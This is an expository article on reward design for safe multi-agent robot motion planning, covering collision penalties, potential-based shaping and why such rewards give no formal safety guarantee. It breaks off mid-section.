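# Reward design for safe multi-agent motion planning, and why it gives no formal guarantee

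## Background: learning to move in a shared space

Multi-agent motion planning is the problem of moving several robots, drones or vehicles through a shared space so that each reaches its own goal without hitting another or an obstacle. It arises in warehouse fleets, drone swarms and road traffic. One approach is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the machines practise in simulation and a training algorithm uses a numerical reward to adjust the rule by which they choose their motions. Reaching a goal increases the reward, and collisions reduce it. Reward design means choosing those amounts and everything else that counts towards the reward. A reward of this kind discourages collisions but does not guarantee that none will occur.

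### Robots crossing a room

A common test puts robots on a circle and sends each one to the opposite side. *CoRL-MPPI* (Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues, 2025) used a circle 14 metres across and disc-shaped robots with a radius of 0.30 metres and a top speed of one metre per second. A robot alone needs 14 seconds to cross at top speed. When several robots cross at once, their straight paths all meet at the centre, and they would all arrive there after seven seconds. Some of them have to slow down or swerve, and the task does not specify which ones.

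An agent is one robot, drone or vehicle that chooses its own motion. Its state holds what is needed to predict its movement, here position and heading, and the joint state strings together the states of all the agents. At each time step, a tenth of a second in this test, every agent picks an action: a speed and a turning rate. The dynamics then give the next state. Dergachev and colleagues write them as

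x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + G(x(t)) · v(t),

where v is the chosen action plus random noise, since motors never execute a command exactly. F and G also encode what a vehicle cannot do. A car-like robot, for instance, cannot turn on the spot.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, subtract obstacles from the workspace and require every agent to stay in the remaining free space. Their agents sense and communicate only within a fixed range. In the circle test the sensing range is 15 metres, more than the width of the circle, but the learned rule receives only the distance and bearing of the goal and of a fixed number of nearest neighbours. These inputs don't include velocities, so at any one instant an approaching neighbour and a stationary one can produce identical inputs.

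### Why learning competes with planning

Engineers had algorithms for this task long before they trained neural networks for it. Multi-agent path finding lays a grid over the map and computes paths for the whole team together. Such planners can guarantee near-optimal paths on the grid, but Wang and colleagues note that they need substantial computation for large teams and typically assume that robots follow the planned paths faithfully. In geometric methods such as optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot uses its neighbours' current velocities to choose a velocity that avoids them, assuming that they do their share of the avoiding. ORCA is fast, and provably collision-free while that assumption holds. However, it plans only one step ahead, and Dergachev and colleagues attribute oscillation and gridlock to this.

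Learning moves the heavy computation into training. Afterwards, each robot runs a network on its own sensor data at every time step, with no central computer, and adding robots only requires more copies of the same network. But a network may do badly in layouts unlike the ones it trained on.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

The learned rule is the policy, written π(a | o): the probability of choosing action a given observation o. An episode is one run of the task, from the start positions until every agent has arrived, something has gone wrong or the time is up. After each step the agent receives a reward r, a single number. The return adds these numbers up over the episode, with later rewards usually counting less:

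return = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 140 steps away, the length of the bare crossing, counts for about a quarter as much as an immediate one. The penalty for a collision that far away shrinks in the same proportion. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random start positions, motor noise and the policy's own random choices.

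Dergachev and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use a policy-gradient method, which works in a loop. The simulator runs episodes with the current policy and records observations, actions and rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates what return to expect from each situation. For each recorded action the algorithm compares the return that followed with this expectation, and the difference is the action's advantage A. It then shifts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

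A · ∇ log π(a | o), with the gradient ∇ taken over θ,

so that an action becomes more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The loop starts again with the new policy. Both groups use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a variant that also limits how far one update can move the policy.

This takes a lot of training. Dergachev and colleagues trained each policy for 60 million simulation steps with 32 robots, or about 1.9 billion robot-steps. At a tenth of a second per step, that equals about six years of driving for a single robot. Early in training, a policy behaves almost at random and collides constantly, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

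### What several learners add

When a robot trains alone, the same action in the same situation has the same odds of success throughout training, but when several robots train together, those odds can change because the other robots' behaviour changes as they learn. A gap that was safe to enter early in training may be unsafe later. In independent PPO, the method used for the circle results, each robot treats the others as part of the environment and learns from its own observations and rewards. Since the robots are identical, they share one set of network parameters, and a single policy learns from the experience of all 32.

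The standard formal model of a cooperating team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, a shared reward, an observation for each agent, and a discount factor or time limit. Each agent must act only on its own history of observations. If all agents observed the full state, the time needed to find the best joint policy would grow polynomially with the size of the problem, but under this restriction it grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. Finding an optimal policy for a roomful of robots is therefore infeasible in practice, and training aims instead for one that performs well.

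A central computer could choose all the robots' actions instead, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. With five possible actions per robot, eight robots have 390,625 joint actions and 32 robots have about 2 × 10²².

Most cooperative methods therefore use centralized training with decentralized execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a design principle that many algorithms share. During training, the critic Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) can use the full joint state s and the actions of all N agents, while each policy π(a | o) uses only its own agent's observation o. After training, the agents run their policies without the critic. In the circle test, such a critic could recognize that a third robot's swerve led to a near miss, and so judge each action more accurately. It does not extend what a robot can sense while driving.

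### Safety and liveness

"Safety" here means the absence of collisions. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens. Let S be the set of joint states in which no robot touches another or an obstacle. The team is safe if, from every start in S, its joint state always stays in S. On the circle, this requires the centres of any two robots to remain more than 0.60 metres apart. The liveness property is that every robot eventually reaches its goal.

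Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the two requirements for a small Pac-Man game as G(¬ghost) ∧ F(food), which means always avoid the ghost and eventually get the food. The crossing robots need the same formula, with collisions replacing the ghost and each robot's arrival replacing the food.

A team can satisfy the safety requirement perfectly by never moving, but then nobody gets across. If everyone drives straight ahead at full speed, the team satisfies the liveness requirement only until its members collide in the middle. The designer has to produce behaviour between these extremes using a single number as the reward. Raising the penalty for collisions makes standing still more attractive, while raising the reward for progress makes tight gaps worth the risk.

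Trained policies sometimes get stuck. Wang and colleagues tested one in a corridor five metres long and 1.5 metres wide, with traffic from both ends. With six or eight robots, no run ended with every robot at its goal. Their pictures show a lasting standstill, although the success figure alone does not distinguish stalled runs from crashed ones. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports the same tension between avoiding other robots and getting work done in very small teams. Two robots learned to balance these aims, but learning had less effect with three.

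A single collision disproves safety, but no finite recording can disprove liveness, because the robots might still arrive later. Experimenters therefore set a time limit, and both groups chose 1,000 steps. On the circle, that is 100 seconds, about seven times as long as an unobstructed crossing takes.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that no collision occurs or that its probability stays below a bound. The assumptions usually concern the dynamics, the sensors and the behaviour of the other agents. If one of these assumptions fails on the real robots, the proof no longer applies to them. A test record with no collisions is much weaker evidence than a proof. A team that collides in a quarter of its crossings would still complete a set of ten without a collision about once in 18 attempts.

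The strictest guarantee is that every trajectory of the joint state stays in S, for any permitted start and any disturbance within the assumed limits. Proofs of this guarantee often use a control barrier function, which is nonnegative on a safe set and comes with a condition on actions that keeps the system in that set. Designers usually enforce this condition with a safety filter, which changes or replaces a policy's action when the action fails a safety check.

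A guarantee with bounded probability tolerates some collisions, so it matters a great deal which event the bound refers to. Dergachev and colleagues count an action as safe with respect to a neighbour if the probability that the two overlap at the next step is at most δ. If δ is 0.001, the per-step bounds add up to 1 over 1,000 steps, which places no limit on the probability of a collision during the run. If the risk were at its limit at every step and the steps were independent, 63 percent of runs would contain a collision between that pair.

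The weakest of the guarantees limits an average, such as the expected number of collisions per run. If every collision counts in full, this limit also bounds the probability of a collision. An expected number of 0.01 means that at most one run in a hundred contains a collision. With discounting, the limit no longer bounds that probability. With γ at 0.99, a policy that collides once in every run, at step 500, has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, which is under a limit of 0.01. Goodall and colleagues note that a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations far into the future, and that a limit on an expectation does not control each trajectory. Expected return is also an average, and it combines collisions with arrivals and progress.

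### What the experiments measure

Test results are frequencies, and their denominators vary. A collision rate may count collisions per episode, per agent or per kilometre. A success rate may be the share of agents that reach their goals or the share of episodes in which all of them do. If 32 robots try to cross the room and one pair collides and stops in every run while the rest arrive, the success rate is 94 percent per agent but zero per episode.

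Dergachev and colleagues count an episode as successful if every robot comes within 0.3 metres of its goal before the time limit and no robots collide. Without the planner they build around it, their learned policy succeeded in 37 percent of the circle runs and ended in a collision in 53 percent. In the remaining 10 percent, no robots collided but at least one failed to reach its goal in time. Reported sample sizes also need checking. Wang and colleagues state that they ran 100 episodes per setting, but their success rate of 8.82 percent for four robots in the corridor cannot come from 100 episodes.

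Deadlock means that agents block one another and stop making progress without colliding. The basic test in Wang and colleagues detects a deadlock when an agent's average progress over a window of recent steps falls below a threshold and enough of its neighbours have also stalled. The number of deadlocks counted therefore depends on the chosen threshold and window.

Travel time can be measured in several ways. *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark for routing many robots, uses flowtime, which is usually the sum of all arrival times, and makespan, the last arrival time. Dergachev and colleagues report delay, the extra time compared with driving straight to the goal at top speed. They average it over successful runs only, and leave out any setting in which fewer than half the runs succeeded. A method that fails in the hardest runs can therefore look faster than one that completes them.

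## The terms of a collision-avoidance reward

*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) first states the task without a reward, as an optimization problem. A robot must minimize its expected time to the goal while the centres of any two robots always stay at least the sum of their radii apart. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward at each step and has no separate way to impose that condition, so the paper replaces it with a penalty. A robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision.

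Later designers kept these two terms and added others, mostly to speed up learning or smooth the motion. *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2017) trained wheeled robots to steer directly from laser scans. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trained simulated teams and then flew up to five small quadrotors. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used ground robots with 36-beam laser scanners. In the table, d is the gap to the nearest robot in metres, and the last column keeps the paper's symbols.

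| Term | Chen and colleagues | Long and colleagues | Gadipudi and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1 | 15 | 450 at the start, falling to 300 at the time limit | β_A |
| Progress | none | 2.5 per metre gained | about 1 per metre gained, plus up to 0.02 per step for heading towards the goal | w₀ per metre gained, plus terms for the team's progress |
| Collision | −0.25 | −15 | −30 for a robot or obstacle, −10 for a wall | β_C |
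| Proximity | −0.1 − d/2 if d is below 0.2 | none | none | three levels, β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < 0 |
| Time | discounting only | discounting only | larger bonus for early arrival, −20 at the time limit | −w₁ per step |
| Turning | none | −0.1 × turning rate, if the rate is above 0.7 | none | β_ω × turning rate |
| Deadlock | none | none | none | β_S for spinning, β_st for stagnation |

Only the ratios between the terms in a column matter, because multiplying every term by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. So a penalty of 30 in one column can be milder than a penalty of 0.25 in another.

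### Getting to the goal

An arrival bonus directly expresses the aim of the task, but a robot collects it only when it arrives. Untrained robots wander at random and almost never earn a positive reward, as Everett, Chen and How (2018) note in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore first trained the network for a few minutes on examples from an older collision-avoidance policy. *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removed the need for this step by changing the reward so that it attracts robots towards their goals along the whole route.

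The usual way to do that is a progress term,

r_progress(t) = w · (d_goal(t−1) − d_goal(t)),

where d_goal is the distance to the goal and w a weight, 2.5 in Long and colleagues. A robot that drives away from its goal loses as much per metre as it gains on the approach, which stops it from collecting points by driving back and forth. The same symmetry discourages useful detours. In the five-metre corridor described earlier, a robot that backed out the whole way to let others through would lose 12.5 points, nearly as much as a collision costs. It would regain them on its second approach, but later and therefore at a discount.

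Designers create time pressure in several ways. Everett and colleagues rely on discounting alone, which makes a later bonus worth less. Gadipudi and colleagues also reduce the bonus itself over time, using the formula 300 · (1 + ½(1 − t/T)) with a time limit T of 1,000 steps. They add a penalty of 20 for running out of time, but with their discount factor of 0.99, this penalty is worth less than 0.001 at the first step, so it has little effect early in an episode.

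Xiao and colleagues subtract a constant w₁ from the reward at every step. Because a collision ends the episode in their task, this can give crashing a higher return than waiting. With γ = 0.99, as before, a permanently stuck robot loses up to 100 · w₁ in discounted reward by waiting. If w₁ is more than a hundredth of the collision penalty, crashing immediately can lose less.

### Keeping away from others

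The collision penalty depends on how the designer defines a collision. Long and colleagues subtract 15 when two robots' centres come closer than two radii, or when a robot's centre comes closer than one radius to an obstacle. Chen and colleagues predict the smallest gap between a robot and its neighbour over the next second, assuming the neighbour keeps its current velocity, and subtract 0.25 if that gap is negative. A robot can therefore be penalised even if the neighbour turns away in time to avoid a collision.

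A pure collision penalty gives no warning, since a gap of one centimetre costs nothing. Proximity penalties fill in the approach. Everett and colleagues use

r_proximity = −0.1 + 0.05 · d, for gaps d between 0 and 0.2.

The 2020 reward is stricter near contact. Its penalty is 1 for a collision and shrinks linearly as the gap widens to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues apply one of three fixed penalties based on the shortest laser reading. That reading does not distinguish a wall from a robot, so in a narrow passage a robot may lose points at every step for being close to walls it cannot avoid.

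Test results suggest that a proximity zone affects the paths robots take. Chen and colleagues measured the smallest gap between robots in each run. With two robots, it averaged 0.199 metres, almost exactly the width of their zone. Robots using ORCA, the geometric method, averaged 0.122 metres. Keeping the larger gap made the learned policy slightly slower than ORCA in some crossings. With eight robots, the learned policy's average smallest gap fell to 0.171 metres, which is inside the zone, so the robots incurred some of the penalty in crowded runs.

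### Smooth motion and standstill

Penalties on turning protect motors and produce steadier paths. In Long and colleagues' paper, the turning rate can't exceed 1, so the largest penalty is 0.1 per step. A robot that turns as hard as it can for ten steps loses 1 point, compared with 15 for a collision, so an emergency swerve is still worthwhile. A much larger weight could discourage the turns that prevent crashes.

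Deadlock is harder to penalize because a robot that is waiting to let another pass looks much like one that is stuck. Xiao and colleagues have separate penalties for spinning and for stagnation, but they describe both as responding to a low forward speed combined with a high turning rate. Two robots that stand facing each other without turning would incur neither. They would still lose w₁ and incur a proximity penalty at every step, but so would a robot that drives normally past a nearby wall. A penalty on low speed alone would apply to the deadlocked robots, but also to every robot that gives way.

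### One encounter, step by step

Gadipudi and colleagues give enough constants to work through an example of two robots crossing paths. Robot A drives from west to east and robot B from south to north. Each starts four metres from the point where their paths cross and eight metres from its goal. A time step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a robot at the top speed of two metres per second covers 0.1 metres per step. Each robot has a radius of 0.15 metres, so two robots collide when their centres come within 0.30 metres of each other. A robot arrives when it is within half a metre of its goal. In the simpler of the paper's two motion models, robots start and stop instantly.

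If A and B both drive straight on, they collide at step 38, when each is 0.2 metres short of the crossing point. If B waits for the first five steps (0.25 seconds), A passes in front of it with a gap of about 6 centimetres. The progress term here is d_goal(before) − 0.99 · d_goal(after).

| Moment | Distance to goal after the step | Progress | Heading | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B waits, steps 1 to 5 | 8.0 m | 0.080 | 0 | – | 0.080 each |
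| B sets off, step 6 | 7.9 m | 0.179 | 0.020 | – | 0.199 |
| B passes behind A, step 42 | 4.3 m | 0.143 | 0.020 | – | 0.163 |
| B arrives, step 80 | 0.5 m | 0.105 | 0.020 | 438 | 438.125 |
| If B had not waited: collision, step 38 | 4.2 m | 0.142 | 0.020 | −30 | −29.838 |

A never slows down, and its discounted rewards add up to 217.4. B gets 206.8, which is 10.6 points less, because it gives way. If neither waits and the collision ends the episode, each gets −14.9.

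B therefore gains about 222 points by waiting. The collision penalty accounts for only 20.7 of them after discounting, and nearly all the rest comes from the arrival bonus that B would have lost in a collision. If the simulator instead subtracted 30 once and let both robots drive on, B would gain only about 10 points by waiting. The rule for ending an episode can matter more than the size of the collision penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues train with a safety filter that corrects unsafe actions, so their collision terms never take effect during training.

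The reward also doesn't specify which robot should wait, and each robot does better if the other one waits. Chen and colleagues found that during training, robots often drove straight toward their goals and relied on the other to yield. To discourage this, they subtracted 0.1 from the training value of a robot that arrived with little delay while the other was badly delayed, a change they call crucial.

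### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

B earns 0.08 for each step it stands still. This reward follows from a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, though it looks like a mistake. They studied reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, and traced some of its well-known "bugs" to rewards that lack a particular form.

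To get that form, the designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential. In the encounter, Φ is minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Now add up these rewards over an episode, discounting as usual:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + …
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀).

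The potentials in the sum cancel, except for the first one and a remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) after T steps. The remainder vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so the sum then depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the encounter, the progress terms add 7.76 points to A's return and 7.78 to B's over their whole journeys, both close to the starting distance of 8. B loses nothing through the progress term by waiting, because the 0.08 it receives per waiting step makes up for the later progress. In the run that ends in a collision, the sum is only 5.13 because the episode stops with a sizeable remainder. For the cancellation to be exact, the designer has to give all final states the same potential, usually zero.

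Long and colleagues leave the discount factor γ out of their progress term. The term therefore equals a potential-based term minus 0.025 times the remaining distance to the goal, which acts as an implicit time penalty. This penalty is 0.2 points per step at eight metres from the goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. If an added reward is not a potential difference, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy score highest.

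### Several learners

The proof concerns a single learner in an environment that follows fixed rules. With several learners, there is generally no one policy that is best regardless of what the others do, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. If A and B can choose only between driving on and waiting, their encounter has two pure equilibria, one in which only A waits and one in which only B waits.

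Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. If the policies of all other agents are held fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent task. The shaping terms shift its return by the same amount whatever it does, so its best reply doesn't change. Since this holds for each agent, shaping neither removes nor adds equilibria, even if only some of the agents receive the extra reward.

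Shaping may still lead learning to a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko showed that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the table's initial values. These values steer early exploration, and one agent's exploration affects what all the others experience. In the crossing, shaping could therefore influence which robot learns to wait. It could also lead a team to an equilibrium with a lower total return, because independent learners are not guaranteed to find the best one.

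*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that these proofs cover only the case where a state's potential stays the same throughout learning. A designer who adjusts the potential during training can keep the cancellation by using the same value when the agent leaves a state as when it entered.

### Why a proximity penalty changes the best behaviour

A potential-based term adds the same total to every path from a given start. An ordinary proximity penalty lowers the total only for paths that come too close, so it cannot be a potential difference and can change which path is best.

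For example, the same encounter, still with γ = 0.99, can use the constants of Everett and colleagues, with a reward of 1 for arrival and their proximity penalty within 0.2 metres. Robot B spends four steps inside A's zone if it waits five steps, but stays outside if it waits eight.

| B's discounted rewards | Waits 5 steps | Waits 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.452 | 0.439 |
| Proximity | −0.252 | 0 |
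| Total | 0.200 | 0.439 |

Without the proximity penalty, five steps is the better choice. With it, eight steps is clearly better.

A potential can also depend on distance, for example with Φ equal to −0.1 inside the zone and zero outside. B then loses 0.099 on entering, gains 0.001 for each further step inside and gains 0.1 on leaving. After discounting, these amounts sum to exactly zero. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used potential-based shaping to encourage simulated football players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates. In theory, such a term affects how the players explore but not which equilibria exist.

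A potential-based term is often not enough for robots because it cannot change the best policy. A designer who wants robots to keep an extra 0.2 metres apart, because their sensors and motors are imprecise, needs that policy to change. The plain penalty can change it, but the robots then take longer, and a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can still make a close pass worthwhile.

### Errors in published rewards

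Designers often get these terms wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. The sample included every such publication that the reviewers found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from driving-specific outlets. The review identified several kinds of design problems that recurred across the publications. It predates the newer rewards described here, so it leaves open whether practice has improved since.

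Many of the checks work for any function that scores whole trajectories, and comparing two trajectories by hand is enough to find some mistakes. For example, Chen and colleagues printed the proximity term as −0.1 − d/2. The penalty is then 0.105 for a pass at one centimetre and 0.195 at 19 centimetres, so inside the zone the robot does better by going closer. They probably meant a plus sign, which would make the penalty fade from 0.1 at contact to zero at the edge of the zone. Three of the four authors printed a plus sign in the 2018 paper, but with a factor of 0.05 instead of one half. That penalty only falls from 0.1 at contact to 0.09 at the edge, so a robot already inside the zone gains almost nothing by moving slightly further away. The measured gaps of about 0.2 metres do not show which formula the original program used, because the penalty stops at that distance in every version.

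The length of a time step can cause a less visible error. A proximity penalty usually applies at every step, while the penalty for a collision that ends the episode applies once. In the encounter with a five-step wait, B's four steps near A add up to a penalty of 0.38 before discounting, more than the 0.25 that Everett and colleagues subtract for a collision. At ten steps per second instead of twenty, the same pass would incur about half that penalty. Multiplying the proximity penalty by the length of the time step removes this dependence and lets the designer choose its weight per second spent too close.

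## How large the collision penalty should be

Gadipudi and colleagues set the collision penalty to at most a tenth of the arrival bonus, while Long and colleagues set it equal to the bonus. The ratio of penalty to bonus determines how much collision risk is worth taking, and comparing two policies gives a rough estimate of that risk.

### The break-even crash probability

Suppose a bold policy drives into every gap. It crashes with probability p and otherwise always arrives. A cautious policy never crashes but arrives only with probability q, because it sometimes waits until the time is up. If arrival earns G, a collision costs C and there is no discounting, the expected returns are

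bold: (1 − p)·G − p·C
cautious: q·G.

The bold policy has the higher return whenever

p < (1 − q)·G / (G + C).

If q = 0.95, then with Chen and colleagues' arrival bonus of G = 1 and collision penalty of C = 0.25, the bold policy is better if it crashes in fewer than 4 percent of its runs. With G = C, as in Long and colleagues, the limit is 2.5 percent. Without any penalty it would be 5 percent, since a crashed robot loses its arrival bonus anyway. A penalty as large as the bonus therefore only halves the limit. In a team of 32 robots, a risk of 2.5 percent per robot means an average of 0.8 crashed robots per run, or one collision between two robots every two and a half runs.

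To lower the limit to one crash in a million runs, the designer needs a penalty of about 50,000 · G.

This trade can arise even if the cautious policy never fails. With γ = 0.99, a robot that always arrives, but five steps (half a second) later than the bold one, collects 95 percent of the bold robot's bonus. If crashes happen at about the time of arrival, the same limits apply to this slower robot.

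Training compares many policies between these two extremes, and for all of them C/G is the number of additional arrivals needed to offset one additional crash. At C = 0.25 · G, four additional crashes increase the total reward if they bring more than one additional arrival.

### When a finite penalty is enough

If chance plays no part in the motion, a finite penalty can rule out crashes under the best policy, even though an exchange rate seems to imply that some will always be accepted. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Safe Value Functions*, using the idea of a viable state, from which some choice of actions avoids collision for ever. A robot that is one metre from a wall and needs two metres to stop is no longer in a viable state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

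The theorem assumes deterministic motion, bounded rewards, runs that end at a failure, and an upper limit T on the time between leaving the viable states and failing. Under these assumptions, if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy that starts in a viable state never fails and earns at least as much as any other policy that avoids failure. Raising the penalty further does not affect these policies, because they never incur it.

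A simplified version of the proof shows where the threshold comes from. Let H be the highest return, leaving the penalty aside, that any policy can collect, and let L be the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. After a fatal action the crash follows within T steps, so the return is at most H − γᵀ·C. A safe action leads to a return of at least L. The safe action is therefore better if

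C > (H − L) / γᵀ.

Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the required penalty by 1.65 for T = 50 and by about 152 for T = 500. A small warehouse robot that stops within a few steps needs hardly any correction. A loaded lorry at motorway speed takes several seconds to stop, or about 50 steps of 0.1 seconds.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot on a shelf. It loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains one point during a one-second fall, then breaks and receives a penalty of C. Without discounting, a robot at the near edge gets −5 for staying on the shelf and 1 − C for driving off, so it stays if C is greater than 6. If discounting shrinks a reward to 37 percent of its value within a second, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4. If the same shrinkage takes only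 a fifth of a second, the threshold rises to 59, because the penalty is heavily discounted by the time the robot breaks.

The penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. If the robot earns points only for completing its task safely, any positive penalty is enough. In a simplified satellite model with γ = 0.6, a reward of one point per step near the target orbit, regardless of speed, raised the threshold to 111 because the satellite could collect points while already moving too fast to avoid failure. A different reward, which subtracted points for high speed and thrust, made safe states less attractive and required a penalty of 136.

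Common motion-planning rewards raise the threshold in the same two ways. A progress term rewards a robot that is already bound to crash, and a penalty per time step reduces the return of a robot that waits safely. The second effect explains, for example, why the permanently stuck robot could do better by crashing than by incurring the penalty w₁ at every step forever.

The theorem applies to a single controller that knows the full state. This could be a central computer that steers the whole team, if a crash by any robot counts as failure. The theorem applies to a robot that decides alone only if the other robots follow fixed, deterministic rules and its inputs contain everything relevant.

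### Motion that involves chance

The theorem still holds if the policy chooses actions at random, because at least one of the best policies in such a problem is always deterministic. Random disturbances to the robot's motion are a bigger difficulty. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over if there are states in which the robot can remain safe under any disturbance. If no such states exist, they consider zero risk the wrong requirement and expect a penalty to make the resulting policies worse.

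If every possible crossing has at least a one in a thousand chance of a crash and C is above 999 · G, the break-even formula implies that the best policy is never to set off.

A designer may want to permit a small risk, but a fixed penalty is a poor way to specify it. In an example from the paper, a robot can take a safe action that earns nothing or a risky one that earns a point and leads to failure. The designer allows the risky action one time in ten. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the policy scores the same however often it takes the risky action. This is one reason some methods set a limit on risk and adjust the penalty automatically.

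Even without noise, a penalty that rises gradually from zero works differently from a fixed penalty for a crash. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) considers a vehicle that should stay inside a region and is penalized by its distance outside it, divided by a small number ε. As ε shrinks, the best achievable objective value approaches that of a vehicle that never leaves the region. For any positive ε, the penalty still permits excursions, because it is close to zero just outside the boundary and cutting a corner can be worthwhile. Similarly, if a proximity penalty fades to zero at the edge of its zone, a robot may still clip the edge to save time.

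### Why a large penalty is hard to learn from

A penalty large enough to discourage reckless driving may make the best policy very hard to find. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, whose return R lies between −1 and 1 unless there is an accident, in which case R = −C. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by p·C. If p·C is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres has a higher expected return than a careful one. The researchers conclude that C must be far above 1/p. For small p, the break-even formula has the same form, requiring a penalty of about (1 − q)·G/p.

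The difficulty is the variance of the return, E[R²] − E[R]². Accidents alone contribute p·C² to the first term, while the size of the mean is at most p·C + (1 − p). Hence

Var(R) ≥ p·C² − (p·C + 1 − p)²,

which is roughly p·C² when p is small and C is well above 1/p.

If the probability of a collision in an episode is p = 0.001 and the penalty is C = 10,000, the variance of the return is at least 99,879 and the standard deviation is about 316. Collision-free returns, by contrast, differ by at most two points. Estimating a policy's average return to a standard error of 0.1 would take about ten million episodes, whereas 100 would be enough if there were no collisions. For p = 10⁻⁹ and C = 10¹⁰, the variance is about 10¹¹.

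This noise carries over into policy-gradient updates. Most batches contain no accident and provide no direct information about the penalty. When an accident occurs, it can outweigh everything else in its batch. The usual remedy is to subtract the critic's estimate of the return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much here, because the critic has to learn its estimate from the same rare accidents.

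Whatever the penalty, it takes an average of 1/p episodes to see one accident. In the demonstration by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, cars from two roads merge and cross over in about 25 seconds. A billion such merges would take nearly 800 years of driving. A simulator can reduce the number of episodes needed by starting them in dangerous situations, but the designer has to know which situations are dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead place hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system.

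### The best policy and the one that training finds

The two results are compatible because the theorem describes a policy that is already optimal, while the variance argument concerns how many episodes it takes to find a good one. Garg and colleagues cite both in their survey, noting that a finite penalty suffices for the optimal policy but that too large a penalty often gives worse results in practice.

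The results also differ in what they assume about the policy. In the theorem, the policy can choose the best action for each state separately. Once a state is no longer viable, a crash is certain, so the penalty counts in full apart from discounting. A real policy often has to use one action for several states. The robots in the circle test, for instance, cannot always tell a stationary neighbour from an approaching one. Suppose driving on is right in 999 of a thousand such cases and causes a crash in the other. Because the policy has to choose one action for all thousand, the crash counts for only a thousandth of its penalty. C then has to be about a thousand times the gain from driving on to make stopping the better choice.

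Neural networks create a similar dependence even when the inputs are complete, because changing their parameters affects their outputs for many states. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty still suffices. They recommend the smallest sufficient penalty, although designers can seldom calculate it.

### Robots that learn to stand still

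Even a modest penalty can stop a team from moving. In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained small teams of simulated drones to explore buildings. The reward was the newly mapped area divided by the most that one drone can map in a time step. Following earlier work with a single agent, they added a penalty of 3 for a collision. This was small for a skilled team, since three steps of perfect exploration would have made up for it, but the drones learned to stay where they were.

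The calculation is different early in training. A robot that stands still earns nothing, so, using the symbols from the break-even example, moving is better only if (1 − p)·G > p·C. The table applies this condition to policies at different stages of training and compares them with the cautious policy that arrives 95 percent of the time.

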